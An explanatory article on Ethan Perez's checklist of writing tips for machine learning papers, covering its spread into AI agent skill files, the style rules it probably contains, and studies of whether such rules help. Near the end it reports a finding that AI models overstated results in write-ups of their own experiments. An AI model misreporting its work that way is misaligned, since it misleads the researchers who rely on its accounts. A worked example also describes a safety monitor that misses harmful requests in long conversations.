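# Ethan Perez's "Easy Paper Writing Tips" for machine learning papers

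## What is the checklist, and who uses it?

"Easy Paper Writing Tips" is a short checklist for making machine learning papers clearer. Ethan Perez, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote it and keeps it on his personal website. Most of the tips are about word choice and sentence style, and the bottom of the page links to fuller advice on writing computer science papers.

Perez leads a team at Anthropic that works on adversarial robustness and AI control (using an AI system safely even if it may be working against its users), according to MATS's mentor page *Ethan Perez*. MATS is a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced ones. Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela advised Perez's PhD at New York University, according to FAR.AI's profile *Ethan Perez*. He joined Anthropic in 2022, according to the page *Ethan Perez* from the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours.

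First authors have the most use for such a checklist. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work and most of the writing. Supervisors and collaborators comment on drafts, but the first author has to turn the experiments into a title, an abstract, an introduction, figures with captions, an account of the method and results, a comparison with earlier work and a discussion of limitations. All this has to fit within a page limit, which is usually seven to nine pages at a main conference, according to Orchestra Research's *Research Paper Writing*, an instruction file for AI agents. Extra material goes into an appendix, which reviewers don't have to read.

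Advice on papers relies on a few terms. A claim is a specific statement that readers are meant to believe based on the paper's evidence, for instance that a new training method halves a model's rate of false answers. A hedge is a word such as "may", "can" or "possibly" that weakens a statement. A bare pronoun is "this", "these" or "it" standing alone, so the reader must work out what it refers to. The passive voice is a sentence form that can leave out who acted. For example, readers can't tell from "the data were filtered" whether the authors filtered the data or downloaded them already filtered. Figure 1 is a paper's first figure, and it is especially important because many readers look at it before the text.

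### Perez's own account

Perez describes the checklist in one paragraph of a much longer post, *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024), which collects his advice for people who run safety experiments on language models. He recommends the checklist to anyone writing for a machine learning audience and requires it for any paper on which he is the main supervisor. He points to his recent first-author papers as examples of the guidelines in use.

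It is unclear when Perez wrote the checklist. His author page on the forum LessWrong dates the longer post to 29 February 2024, but the post gives no date or history for the checklist. The post now discusses a jailbreaking paper from December 2024, so Perez has edited it since, and he may have added the paragraph on the checklist after the original version. The requirement suggests that he made the checklist as a supervisor, to give to each new first author instead of repeating the same comments on every draft, but that is a guess from how he uses it. His author page also lists later posts on research slides and on code for experiments, so the checklist fits a wider habit of writing down advice.

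The requirement is the strongest evidence that anyone uses the checklist. Perez supervises projects inside and outside Anthropic, and he wrote his project norms largely with junior collaborators in mind, including people on their first research project. But the evidence is his own statement of policy, and he does not explain how he enforces the rule or how many papers it has covered.

### Where writing sits in his wider advice

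Most of *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* is about running experiments quickly. Perez gives rough weights to the qualities he looks for in a strong collaborator. Getting ideas to work quickly counts for 70%, split into 45% for speed of implementation and 25% for the ability to make things work at all. Choosing a project's direction counts for 20%, communicating ideas clearly for 5%, and other qualities, such as being a good teammate, for the remaining 5%.

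Under the heading weighted at 5%, Perez describes Slack messages, plots and live presentations but doesn't mention papers, so the figure isn't a judgment on paper writing. He judges this kind of communication by how quickly a supervisor can take in a result. He also restricts the weights to highly experimental work on language models, excludes interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings), and expects the numbers to vary with a person's role. The weights can fairly be read to mean that someone who runs few experiments will have little to write about, however well they write.

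Perez's emphasis still differs from that of Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025), Nanda calls treating writing as an afterthought a common and critical mistake, and says he has often understood an idea properly only after writing it up.

Perez divides a project into exploration, execution and writing, with execution taking the vast majority of the time. Writing usually takes two to four weeks or more, and a first paper is at the long end of that range. Some of this time goes to new experiments, because authors trying to make a point clearly discover that they haven't run the experiment that would establish it. So a first author who turns to the checklist in the final weeks may find that a sentence is unclear because a result is missing, which rewording can't fix.

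Perez's advice on reading papers may matter more to a writer than any of these numbers. He thinks reading is mostly a worse use of time than running one's own experiments. For work only loosely related to the reader's own, he recommends reading the title and abstract, then Figure 1, and usually nothing more. He suggests reading the introduction only if the paper is badly written and the reader still can't tell what the authors did. By that standard, the writer has failed if a reader from a neighbouring field needs the introduction. Perez recommends reading papers directly in one's own area from start to finish, perhaps including the appendix, but he thinks such papers are rare.

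Most people who come across a given paper work on something else, so under Perez's plan most of them will see only its title, its abstract and one figure. Those parts have to convey the main claim without relying on terms defined later, and the caption of Figure 1 has to make sense to someone who has read almost nothing else. Clear writing later in the paper helps only the few who read that far, though they matter a good deal because they are the most likely to build on the work and need the details that everyone else skips. An author with only an afternoon to apply the checklist would do best to start with the abstract and that caption.

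Perez may be a fairly typical reader. Sebastian Farquhar, also of Google DeepMind, similarly warns in *How to Write ML Papers* (2024) that many readers will skip all the text and go straight to Figure 1. *ML Paper Writing Philosophy & Best Practices*, a reference file for AI agents, states that reviewers always read the abstract and that more than 90% of them skim the introduction. The file attributes these figures to "studies of reviewer behavior" without naming one, so they add little to what two experienced researchers report from their own practice.

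### Documented use

Perez's advice in general circulates widely in AI safety, but this doesn't show that the checklist does too. By mid-2026, more than twenty posts and comments on LessWrong and its sister site, the EA Forum, linked to *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, a longer post that covers everything from keyboard shortcuts to flu vaccination. The links appeared in a curriculum for MATS, application notices for the research programme LASR Labs and a guide to doing a doctorate in AI safety, among other places. One of Perez's research fellows also turned the post into flashcards. Readers of the longer post can take away its advice on fast experiments without ever opening the checklist.

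The same gap appears in the reading list for MAIA's *Week 8*, the closing session of a course by MIT's AI alignment group. The recommended readings include a 2024 item by Perez, "Bottom-Up Alignment Research", but for paper writing the organisers recommended Nanda's guide.

The clearest record of outside use is in instruction files for AI agents, often called "skills", which an agent loads when a matching task comes up. Orchestra Research compiled the writing advice in one of these files, for papers aimed at six large conferences. Its table of sources links to "Easy Paper Writing Tips" and describes Perez's contribution as "micro-level clarity tips", alongside entries for Nanda, Farquhar and four other sources.

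Hermes, an AI agent from the company Nous Research, includes the skill in its default installation. The skill's main file has Perez's name and the link, but the tips are in *ML Paper Writing Philosophy & Best Practices*, a companion document for agents that need more detail. The opening line of that document lists five researchers whose advice it compiles and omits Perez, although a later section under his name sets out rules credited to him.

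Copies of the skill have spread. agentskill.sh, a directory of such files, reproduces the line in Orchestra Research's original that links to the checklist. Playbooks' *ml-paper-writing*, an entry in another directory, describes a version in a second collection as most likely a fork, meaning a copy that its new owner can change separately. The only large number connected with the skill is in agentskill.sh's *ml-paper-writing*, an entry from June 2026, which lists 9,400 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Stars are roughly bookmarks, and these belong to Orchestra Research's whole collection of research skills. They are evidence that many people noticed the collection, but they don't measure how many wrote a paper with it or whether Perez's tips changed what anyone wrote.

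On 11 January 2026 the GitHub user max-andr (2026) published *Comprehensive ML Paper Writing Guide*, a set of standing instructions for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, on writing and polishing papers. The guide merges publicly posted advice from Perez, Nanda, Jakob Foerster of Oxford and Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley, and ranges from the choice of claims to the punctuation of equations. It does not mention the checklist by title, but the checklist is very probably its source for Perez's advice, because some of its wording rules, such as rewriting "X's Y" as "the Y of X", match rules that *ML Paper Writing Philosophy & Best Practices* credits to Perez. The guide does not mark which rule came from whom, so it can't be used to reconstruct what Perez wrote. Another GitHub user, Alasdair MacLullich, copied the file the same day.

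### Drafting with and without AI

These files change who applies the advice. Perez requires human authors to use the checklist, so they have to notice unclear sentences themselves and decide what they meant. Orchestra Research instructs its agent to "deliver complete drafts, not questions" and allows it to draft the abstract, introduction, methods, experiments and related work on its own, with notes for the scientist, who corrects the drafts afterwards.

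John Hewitt, who runs a research group at Columbia University, forbids this way of working. His group's *Lab Policy on AI in Writing & Communication* requires a human to write the first draft of everything, including tweets and Slack messages. Hewitt does expect his students to use agents for coding, and he lets them use AI for diagrams in a first draft. He objects to AI-written first drafts because he sees writing as a way of thinking, and as a skill that people lose or never develop if they don't practise it. He also finds that AI text anchors whoever edits it, so that even heavy revision does not undo its influence.

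Hewitt's best example is about mathematics. When he writes out an idea formally for the first time, he often discovers a detail he had been glossing over. A student who writes out the equations and then finds that the code does something different has caught a bug or a misunderstanding. If a model derives the equations from code that a model also wrote, the two will agree, and no one will have examined the detail.

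A second rule in the policy requires lab members to be able to answer a colleague's reasonable first follow-up question about their work without consulting an AI assistant. Hewitt also wants students to control their technical terms, because models produce many phrases that sound technical but have no definition. An agent with a good style guide can use such a phrase consistently throughout a paper, in short active sentences, without making the paper any clearer.

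The policy allows a checklist, and even an agent that applies one, once a human has written a draft. Max-andr's file would suit this use, since polishing is half of its stated purpose. Orchestra Research's default would break the policy because the agent writes the first draft.

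## What does the checklist tell a writer to do?

Perez very probably tells writers to put a noun after "this", place the verb early, rewrite possessives, name who acted, cut filler words and avoid contractions. These rules come from two second-hand lists rather than the checklist itself, so the wording and examples may not be his. One list is the section under Perez's name in the companion document, *ML Paper Writing Philosophy & Best Practices*. The other is max-andr's file, which mixes Perez's rules with those of Nanda, Foerster and Steinhardt.

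### Which rules are Perez's?

The rules left after removing the other three researchers' rules from the pooled file are the likely candidates for Perez's. Foerster's *How to ML Paper* accounts for many of the pooled rules, including the advice to delete around a third of the words in a first draft and the ban on using words like "knowledge" for what an algorithm has. The pooled file also forbids the passive voice twice. One entry gives Foerster's reasons, that the passive is clunky and obscures who did what. The other, which is to specify the actor, as in "We find...", closely matches a rule in the companion document's section on Perez. Both men probably gave the rule, and max-andr kept both versions.

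Nanda or Steinhardt may also have given some of the rules below, although Orchestra Research credits Nanda mainly with advice on a paper's narrative and Steinhardt with advice on precise, consistent terms.

The safest rules are those in both lists. Orchestra Research's *Source Bibliography* (2026) dates the companion document's advice to January 2026, the month max-andr published the pooled file. Each list has filler words that the other lacks ("basically" in one, "note that" in the other), so neither looks like a simple copy. The bibliography also specifically credits Perez with "apostrophe unfolding" (rewriting possessives), which makes that rule the best attested.

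| Rule | Companion document, under Perez's name | max-andr's pooled file | Foerster's guide | Probable source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a noun after "this" | Yes | Yes | No | Perez |
| Put the verb early | Yes | Yes | No | Perez |
| Rewrite "X's Y" as "the Y of X" | Yes | Yes | No | Perez |
| Avoid contractions | Yes | Yes | No | Perez |
| Make every sentence add information | Yes | Yes | No | Perez |
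| Open and close paragraphs with clear sentences | Yes | Yes | No | Perez |
| Name who acted | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perez and Foerster |
| Keep to one idea per sentence | Yes | Yes | Split long sentences | Perez and Foerster |
| Avoid similar-sounding words close together | Yes | Yes | Avoid repeated words | Perez and Foerster |
| Cut fillers such as "actually" and "very" | Yes | Yes | Different words, such as "in order to" | Perez |
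| Drop most hedges | No | Yes | Only "can" | Unclear |

The rule on hedges is the least certain to have come from Perez. Orchestra Research's *ML Paper Writing for Top AI Conferences*, the skill's main file, credits the advice to drop "may" and "can" to Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon. But Lipton isn't among max-andr's sources, and the pooled file has a stricter rule, that hedge words "should almost always be dropped". Perez may well have given the same advice as Lipton, or the line may come from Steinhardt or Nanda.

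### Pronouns, verbs and possessives

An invented example shows how the rules work together. Suppose a paper has just reported that a classifier, trained mostly on positive film reviews, mislabels 30% of negative ones. The next sentence has 18 words:

> It can be seen that this may be caused by the model's training data's imbalance, which was fixed.

Bare pronouns are easiest to spot at the start of a clause, where "this" or "it" comes directly before a verb. The remedy is to add a noun, so that "This shows" becomes "This result shows". The reader no longer has to search earlier sentences for the meaning, and a writer who can't choose a noun has found a sentence with no definite meaning. In the example, "this" is the error rate, which brings the sentence to 20 words:

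> It can be seen that this error rate may be caused by the model's training data's imbalance, which was fixed.

The opening "it" refers to nothing, so no noun can replace it. Adding a noun also helps little when the noun is too general. If a paragraph has just reported four results, "this result" is hardly clearer than "this". When "this" can mean only one thing, the noun is unnecessary, and the George Mason University Writing Center's *Revising Prose for Concision* warns that not every "this" needs one.

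Early verbs make sentences easier to parse, according to the pooled file. Writers should look for long subjects, for interruptions between subject and verb, and for openings like "it can be seen that", which have an early verb but one that adds nothing. The informative verb in the example, "caused", is the eleventh word. Cutting the opening makes it the sixth and leaves 15 words:

> This error rate may be caused by the model's training data's imbalance, which was fixed.

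The rule about putting the verb early conflicts with another in the companion document. George Gopen and Judith Swan argued in 1990 that readers give most emphasis to the end of a sentence, so the compilers rewrite "Accuracy improves by 15% when using attention" as "When using attention, accuracy improves by 15%". This moves the verb from second place to fifth. Ending on the number seems worth that small delay in such a short sentence. An early verb matters more when a dozen words separate the subject from its verb.

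Moving a verb forward can also put events in the wrong order. The companion document's example moves "updates the weights" forward in "The gradient, after being computed and normalized, updates the weights," so the reader learns of the update before the two steps that precede it. That does no harm here, but in a description of a long procedure, giving each step its own sentence would be better.

The writer looks for possessive apostrophes and tries rewriting "X's Y" as "the Y of X". Orchestra Research recommends the change only when the original is awkward, while max-andr lists it without that condition. The condition matters because the change can lengthen a phrase that was already clear. "The model's accuracy on the test set" has seven words, and "The accuracy of the model on the test set" has nine. The change helps more with chains of possessives, where the reader has to remember several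 owners before reaching the thing owned. It also helps in mathematics, where an apostrophe after a function's symbol can look like a derivative mark.

The example has a chain of two possessives. Rewriting both mechanically gives 19 words:

> This error rate may be caused by the imbalance of the training data of the model, which was fixed.

The sentence is now four words longer and has a new ambiguity, because "which was fixed" directly follows "the model". But the previous sentence has already identified the model, so "of the model" can go. With "in" for the remaining "of", the sentence has 16 words:

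> This error rate may be caused by the imbalance in the training data, which was fixed.

Like Perez, *Writing Tips*, an online list for people writing papers, recommends avoiding possessives where possible. But replacing them adds words, which conflicts with the usual aim of shortening sentences. *Writing clear and concise sentences*, a page of advice from the University of Edinburgh, says its advice will make a paper shorter, which is useful at conferences with length limits. An author who rewrote every possessive would need to cut words elsewhere to stay within such a limit.

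### Naming who acted

*Dos and Dont's of Writing for Students* (2015) borrows a simple test for the passive voice from the grammar software company Grammarly. If "by zombies" makes sense after the verb, the sentence is passive. "The imbalance was fixed" is passive because "The imbalance was fixed by zombies" makes sense, so the sentence needs to say who fixed it. Adding the phrase to "We fixed the imbalance" gives "We fixed by zombies the imbalance", which doesn't make sense, so that sentence is active.

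The actor matters because a paper describes both its authors' work and other people's. The European Molecular Biology Laboratory's *Scientific writing tips* recommends the active voice so that readers can tell apart what the authors did, what others did and what the authors had already reported. In the example, the authors may have balanced the reviews themselves, in which case they have to describe their procedure, or the dataset's maintainers may have released a corrected version, which the authors have to cite. The author can't settle which it was by rewording the sentence and has to check.

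Suppose the authors did the work. Turning the causal clause round as well would leave "which was fixed" after "this error rate", as though the authors had fixed the errors directly. The rule of one idea per sentence solves the problem, and the result has 15 words:

> The imbalance in the training data may cause this error rate. We fixed the imbalance.

The companion document's version of the rule is "active voice always", which is too strong. "Was fixed" concealed the actor, but "caused by the imbalance" named the cause openly. The passive also kept "this error rate" at the start, next to the sentence that had just reported it. Foerster allows this kind of exception, credited to the researcher Roger Grosse: a passive can be right when the object is the focus of the sentence and has already come up, because putting it first reduces the reader's mental load. On that view, the better version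 has 17 words:

> This error rate may be caused by the imbalance in the training data. We fixed the imbalance.

In methods sections, the actor is nearly always "we", so naming it in every sentence becomes monotonous, and the pooled file recommends a bit of variation. An occasional passive is harmless in these sections because nobody doubts who ran the experiments. It is more harmful next to a description of earlier work, where readers may not be able to tell who did what.

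### Hedges

The next rule removes "may", which takes the strictly active version down to 14 words:

> The imbalance in the training data causes this error rate. We fixed the imbalance.

The earlier edits made the sentence easier to read or supplied a missing fact, but deleting "may" turns a possible cause into a stated fact. The authors should delete it only if they have evidence from a test of that cause. They could train the classifier again on balanced data, keep the number of reviews and everything else the same, and check whether the errors on negative reviews fall.

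If the authors did run the test, they can do better than either version. Suppose the error rate fell to 12%. The author could replace both sentences with one of 12 words:

> Balancing the training data cut this error rate from 30% to 12%.

A writer who stops at "may" and asks why it is there will often think of the numbers this sentence adds. No rule about wording would have produced them, because they weren't in the original.

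"Can" is harder to judge, because writers may use it to say what is possible even when they have no doubt. Foerster treats it as filler, and in his example he changes the claim that one problem "can be reformulated as" a special subset of another to say that it "is a special instance of" the other. The change is right if the two problems match exactly, but if the reformulation needs an extra assumption, "is" makes the sentence false. Similarly, "the model can write working exploits" may rest on a single success, whereas "the model writes working exploits" suggests that it usually succeeds.

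### Fillers and contractions

Moving the verb forward removed "it can be seen that", so the example has no fillers left. Both lists include "actually", "a bit", "fortunately", "very", "really" and unnecessary connectives such as "however". A writer can delete most of these without losing anything. A writer can also cut "Note that", because readers will take note of a sentence without being told to.

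Other entries in the pooled file, such as "to our knowledge" and "try to", need more care because they are hedges. An author who deletes "to our knowledge" from "to our knowledge, no earlier study has tested this" turns a report about a literature search into a claim about every study ever done. Deleting "try to" from "we try to remove duplicates" implies that the removal worked.

Connectives can also add meaning. When the relation between two sentences isn't obvious, "however" may be the only sign that the author sees a conflict. It is unnecessary when the sentences plainly conflict, such as when one reports a gain on short documents and the next reports a loss on long ones.

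Avoiding contractions is the least important item on the checklist. The companion document recommends "do not" over "don't" because it is more formal, as is conventional in academic papers. The change takes almost no effort, but it adds a word without making anything clearer, so a writer short of time could skip it.

### Rules for whole sentences and paragraphs

Besides the rules about particular words, Perez probably advises authors to delete sentences that only restate earlier ones, and to begin and end each paragraph with a clear sentence. These two rules can be confusing together, because the companion document describes the last sentence of a paragraph as a place to "reinforce or transition", and a sentence that reinforces a point usually restates it. If the final sentence would add nothing, it seems best to end the paragraph on its last piece of evidence.

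The rule against similar-sounding words needs an exception for technical terms. A writer who replaces the second "imbalance" in the example with "skew" to avoid repetition leaves readers wondering whether the two words mean different things. EMBL advises using one term for each concept for this reason. *Writing Tips* makes this exception by limiting its own rule against repetition to "non-key terms".

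### Applying the rules to a finished draft

The order used for the example isn't the best one for a whole paper. It makes sense to delete unnecessary sentences first, so that the author doesn't polish text that will be cut. Hedges on the main claims should come next, because a "may" can be a sign of a missing experiment, which could take days to run. Fixing missing actors and unclear pronouns also requires facts that only the authors know. The author can fix word order, possessives and fillers last.

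| Order | Edit | What a text search can find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Delete sentences that add nothing and split those with two ideas | Nothing reliable, though software can flag long sentences |
| 2 | Check each hedge against the evidence | "May", "can", "might", "possibly", "to our knowledge" and "try to", but not whether the doubt is justified |
| 3 | Name who acted | Some passives, through "was", "were" and "been"; grammar checkers find more |
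| 4 | Put nouns after bare pronouns | "This", "these" and "it", including many uses that are fine |
| 5 | Move verbs forward | Stock openings such as "it can be seen that", but not long subjects |
| 6 | Rewrite awkward possessives and expand contractions | Nearly all of them, through the apostrophe |
| 7 | Cut fillers | Every word on the author's list |

Searching for apostrophes finds both possessives and contractions. In LaTeX, the typesetting system that machine learning conferences use, closing quotation marks are also typed as apostrophes, so the same search finds words in quotation marks, which max-andr's file discourages as a way to slip in imprecise terms.

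The Thesis Whisperer's *de stuffing your writing* (2018), a post for research students, recommends using search and replace to find fillers during the final polish, and deciding each time whether to delete the phrase or replace it with something plainer. Replacing every match at once would also remove each "can" that describes an ability and each "however" that marks a real conflict, and the author would have no list of the sentences whose meaning had changed.

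## Do such rules make papers better, and when do they mislead?

Rules like the checklist's probably help, especially with badly written drafts. The nearest experiments used economics papers, contracts and science abstracts, not machine learning papers, and none tested the checklist. They give good support for keeping a subject close to its verb, but little for blanket rules against hedges and the passive voice. Those rules can also make a paper less accurate.

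### Edited and unedited papers

Feld, Lines and Ross (2023), in *Writing Matters*, tested whether editing alone changes how experts judge research. They collected 30 papers from 22 economics PhD students in New Zealand, and two professional editors spent about six hours in total on each paper. Thirty economists then judged ten papers each, five original and five edited. No economist saw both versions of a paper or knew that any papers had been edited. The editors did not change the research, so any consistent difference in ratings should come from the writing.

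The economists rated the edited versions 0.4 points higher on an 11-point scale (0.2 standard deviations). They also thought the edited versions had better prospects:

| Economists' average estimate | Original version | Change after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of accepting the paper for a conference | 59% | +8.4 percentage points |
| Chance of publication in a good journal | 33% | +4.1 percentage points |
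| Chance of rejecting it without review | 48% | −5.1 percentage points, not statistically significant |

These are large gains for six hours of work. For comparison, Feld and colleagues cite a finding from one economics journal that a paper's chance of passing the first screening rises by 3.7 percentage points if an author was once the editor's colleague.

Badly written drafts seem to gain the most from editing. Eighteen writing experts also rated the papers, and editing clearly improved the papers' scores in the badly written half but only slightly in the other half. In the economists' ratings, editing raised conference acceptance by 11 points for badly written papers and 6 for the rest, but that difference could be due to chance. Only four of the 22 students were native English speakers, so a fluent writer might gain less.

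The editors' guideline overlaps heavily with the checklist. The editors were told to add a noun after a bare "this", keep verbs near their subjects, make the actor the subject, and cut unnecessary words and hedges. But they were also told to reorganise introductions and write more informative titles and section headings. The experiment tested all these changes together, so it can't show how much any one rule contributed. The structural changes may have mattered most, since the economists spent a median of only 4.5 minutes on each paper.

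Lines and Ross worked for the consultancy that did the editing, and both edited papers for the experiment, so they had an interest in a positive result. The design was registered in advance and the judges didn't know about the editing, which reduces this concern. An older experiment had the opposite result. In 1980, J. Scott Armstrong rewrote the conclusions of four management papers, and experts thought less of the clearer versions. Four papers are too few to outweigh the newer study, though some readers may well take difficult prose as a sign of competence.

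The result probably applies best to machine learning readers who skim, as Perez does with most papers. It is less informative about conference reviewers who read closely, because they have time to work out unclear sentences and find weaknesses in the experiments that editing can't fix.

A higher rating also doesn't prove that a reader understood more. *Better Writing in Scientific Publications Builds Reader Confidence and Understanding* (Freeling, Doubleday and colleagues, 2021) measured both. In the study, 170 undergraduates read science abstracts in four styles, which differed in nine features, including length, acronyms, strings of nouns and hedges. They rated how easy each abstract was to read and how confident they were that they understood it, then answered multiple-choice questions on its purpose and main message.

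| Style | Ease of reading (0–100) | Confidence (0–100) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 66 | 62 | 58% |
| Easy | 59 | 58 | 39% |
| Hard | 52 | 55 | 41% |
| Hardest | 44 | 49 | 48% |

Students' confidence rose steadily as the style became easier, but their understanding did not. Those who read the "easy" version were more confident than those who read the "hardest" version, yet answered fewer questions correctly. That difference in scores may be due to chance, but an author who asks colleagues only whether a draft reads well could be misled in the same way. Asking them to state the paper's main claim from memory is safer.

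### Interruptions between subject and verb

The best evidence on individual rules comes from contracts. In *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language*, Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2022) compared contracts with other kinds of text, then ran two experiments with 184 people to test which features make contracts hard to follow. The most harmful was centre-embedding, putting one clause in the middle of another. MIT News' *Objection* reproduces an example from the study, in which a 22-word definition separates "any payment or benefit by the Company" from its verb, "would be". Readers have to remember the unfinished clause while they work through the definition. Moving such definitions into their own sentences improved recall more than any other change. Replacing rare words with common ones also helped, for instance "lessee" with "tenant".

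Even lawyers, who are used to legalese, remember more of a contract when it is simplified. In a follow-up study, more than 100 lawyers recalled about 45% of the original contracts and more than 50% of the simplified versions, according to MIT News' *Even lawyers don’t like legalese*. In the earlier study, non-lawyers recalled about 38% of the originals and between 45% and 50% of the simplified versions. Machine learning researchers are specialists too, so they would probably also find simpler sentences easier to read.

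The gain is probably smaller for a machine learning paper, however. Ken Adams objects in *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese* (2023) that the follow-up study caricatured legal style. One sample contained the word "scienter", which Adams found in only 13 contracts filed with the US securities regulator over 60 days, compared with 3,742 that contained "negligence". The main problem, centre-embedded clauses, is also less common in academic prose. *Even Laypeople Use Legalese* (Martinez, Mollica and Gibson, 2024) found several times as many in US federal laws as in academic texts.

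Machine learning papers still contain sentences like this invented one:

> The classifier, which we trained for three epochs on 40,000 film reviews that two annotators had labelled independently, mislabels 30% of negative reviews.

Sixteen words separate "classifier" from "mislabels". The repair is the same as for the contract:

> The classifier mislabels 30% of negative reviews. We trained it for three epochs on 40,000 film reviews, which two annotators had labelled independently.

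*The Science of Scientific Writing* (George Gopen and Judith Swan, American Scientist, 1990) explains why such interruptions cause trouble. It argues that readers expect certain information in certain places. After a subject, they wait for the verb, because until it arrives they don't know what the sentence is about. They treat anything long in between as an aside, even if it contains the main point. They look for context at the start of a sentence and expect something worth emphasising at the end.

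Gopen and Swan's example is a 42-word sentence from a genetics paper, with 23 words between subject and verb. They suggest giving the interrupting material its own clause if it is important and deleting it if it is an aside, but only the author knows which it is.

The checklist's rule is probably to put the verb early in the sentence, while Gopen and Swan's is to put it right after its subject. A verb that comes late can break the first rule and still follow the second. Gopen and Swan's rule seems better because it targets interruptions between subject and verb, which proved harmful in the contract experiments.

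Gopen and Swan also reject fixed limits on sentence length. They found some ten-word sentences nearly impenetrable and some hundred-word sentences easy to follow. In their view, a sentence is too long when it has more points deserving emphasis than places to emphasise them. An author who splits every long sentence may split some that were already clear. Gopen and Swan argue from rewritten passages and did not measure readers' understanding. The contract experiments support their claim about interruptions but did not test their claim about the ends of sentences.

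### The passive voice

The contract experiments give little support for the ban on passives in max-andr's file. MIT News reports that passives did not make the texts harder to understand.

Other experiments had more mixed results. In *Passives are not hard to interpret but hard to remember*, Paolazzi, Grillo and colleagues (2019) ran four experiments in which people read sentences piece by piece at their own pace. Participants read passive sentences faster than active ones, but in most of the experiments they made more mistakes with passives when asked who had done what to whom. The researchers attribute these mistakes to difficulty remembering passive sentences, not difficulty understanding them at first. A reader of a methods section may have to remember who did what for several pages, so the finding modestly favors active sentences.

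These experiments used sentences like "The singer was pushed by the guitarist", which name both people. The passives that cause trouble in papers, such as "the data were filtered", usually don't say who did the action, so these experiments can't measure how much that omission hurts readers.

Sharon Goldwater recommends the active voice in *Writing clear and concise sentences*, but adds that some passive sentences are "completely clear and appropriate". She objects mainly to passives used only to avoid "I" or "we", since these can be convoluted and hide who acted. She also shows that an active sentence doesn't need a person as its subject. "Our model is described in section 3" can become "Section 3 describes our model".

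Philip Resnik, a computational linguist at the University of Maryland, goes further in *Some advice on writing well for NLP*, a page on natural language processing papers. He sees nothing wrong with an appropriate passive, and sometimes uses one to avoid "we" in papers he writes alone. He also points out that a student who says "we" when defending a dissertation may have to explain which parts were the student's and which were the adviser's. The active voice doesn't solve this problem, since "We filtered the data" doesn't identify which of the two did the filtering.

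It therefore makes more sense to check each passive for a missing actor than to remove all of them.

### Hedges

The rule against hedges is riskier, and neither experiment on better writing tested it separately. Freeling and colleagues changed hedges along with eight other features, and the editing guideline that Feld and colleagues used called for removing only unnecessary hedges.

Authors add some hedges out of politeness, when they have no particular doubt but want to sound modest or avoid offending a colleague. Resnik advises cutting "we think" and "we believe" because readers already assume that authors believe what they publish. Other hedges report uncertainty, and deleting one of these makes the claim sound more certain than the evidence allows. The same word can serve either purpose, so the author has to ask what the doubt is about, and can cut the hedge if there is no answer.

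If there is an answer, a more specific claim is often better than the hedge. Suppose the authors of a paper have built a monitor that flags harmful requests to a chatbot, and write:

> Our monitor may struggle in long conversations.

The authors tested the monitor on 200 harmful requests, all in conversations of more than 50 turns, and it missed 40. They could write:

> Our monitor missed 40 of 200 harmful requests in conversations of more than 50 turns.

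The new sentence has no hedge, yet it is a narrower claim than "Our monitor struggles in long conversations", because it covers only the conversations that the authors tested. If the 200 requests are a fair sample, the authors can also give a 95% confidence interval for the miss rate, here roughly 15% to 26%, which expresses the remaining doubt more precisely than "may". Nanda's guide also treats narrowing a claim as one way to fit it to the evidence. Goldwater applies the idea to single words. She would change "is essentially" to "is" unless the two things differ, in which case she wants the writer to explain how.

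A narrower claim can't replace a hedge when the authors have no direct evidence on the point. Suppose they suspect that the monitor misses these requests because its training data contained no conversations of more than 20 turns. The miss rate doesn't establish the cause, however precisely they report it. They can train the monitor again on longer conversations, leave the explanation out, or hedge it:

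> The monitor may miss these requests because its training data contained no conversations of more than 20 turns. We did not test this explanation.

Here "may" is accurate, and the second sentence explains why. Predictions need hedging too. Authors who tested only English conversations can suspect that the monitor also fails in Japanese, but they can't state it as a result. One hedge is enough, since "may possibly suggest" is longer than "suggests" but no more honest. One of Goldwater's edits does this well, shortening "Our results provide evidence that" to "Our results suggest that" while keeping the doubt.

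The instructions in max-andr's file conflict on hedging. One rule is to drop almost all hedges, but another is to match confidence to the strength of the evidence, and the file lists hedged claims among the acceptable kinds. A human author can resolve the conflict by deleting only the polite hedges. A model editing a single paragraph may not know which experiments the authors ran, so it can't reliably tell polite hedges from real doubts. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI found that AI models' write-ups of their own experiments overstated the results, which makes "drop hedges" a risky instruction to give a model. It would be safer for the model to list the hedges on the main claims and ask the authors what doubt each one expresses.

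### What polished prose still signals

Economists judged the same research more favorably when the paper had been professionally edited. Now that AI can polish any paper in minutes, readers who take good prose as a sign of careful work will often be wrong.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied about two million preprints from 2018 to mid-2024. More complex prose went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference among papers without signs of AI help, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. They used publication as a rough measure of quality and measured complexity by sentence and word length. They identified probable AI assistance by comparing the wording of abstracts with that of abstracts rewritten by GPT-3.5. They found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for the 7,243 submissions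 to ICLR 2024, a leading machine learning conference.

The link between complex prose and publication in human-written papers is only a correlation, so it doesn't show that following the checklist hurts a paper, even though shorter sentences lower the complexity score. Difficult subjects may lead to both complex prose and publishable results. The experiment by Feld and colleagues is a better guide to what happens when an author revises a draft, because it compared two versions of the same paper. The version that economists preferred was slightly simpler on a similar measure.

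Besides weak research, the detection method could explain the pattern in AI-assisted papers. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably misses authors who edit AI text heavily, so the papers it detects may come disproportionately from people who revised little and perhaps also took less care over their experiments.

AI-assisted writing was already common in computer science by then. Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) used data up to September 2024 to estimate that language models had modified up to 22% of the field's papers. Times Higher Education's *AI’s hyperbole ‘making journal abstracts harder to read’* (2025) reports that, in an analysis of more than 820,000 abstracts, words such as "unprecedented" and "exceptional" became more common after ChatGPT's release. Kusumegi and colleagues found that promotional language had also come to predict failure in AI-assisted papers.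 Authors now have an extra reason to cut such words, whether or not AI helped write the draft.

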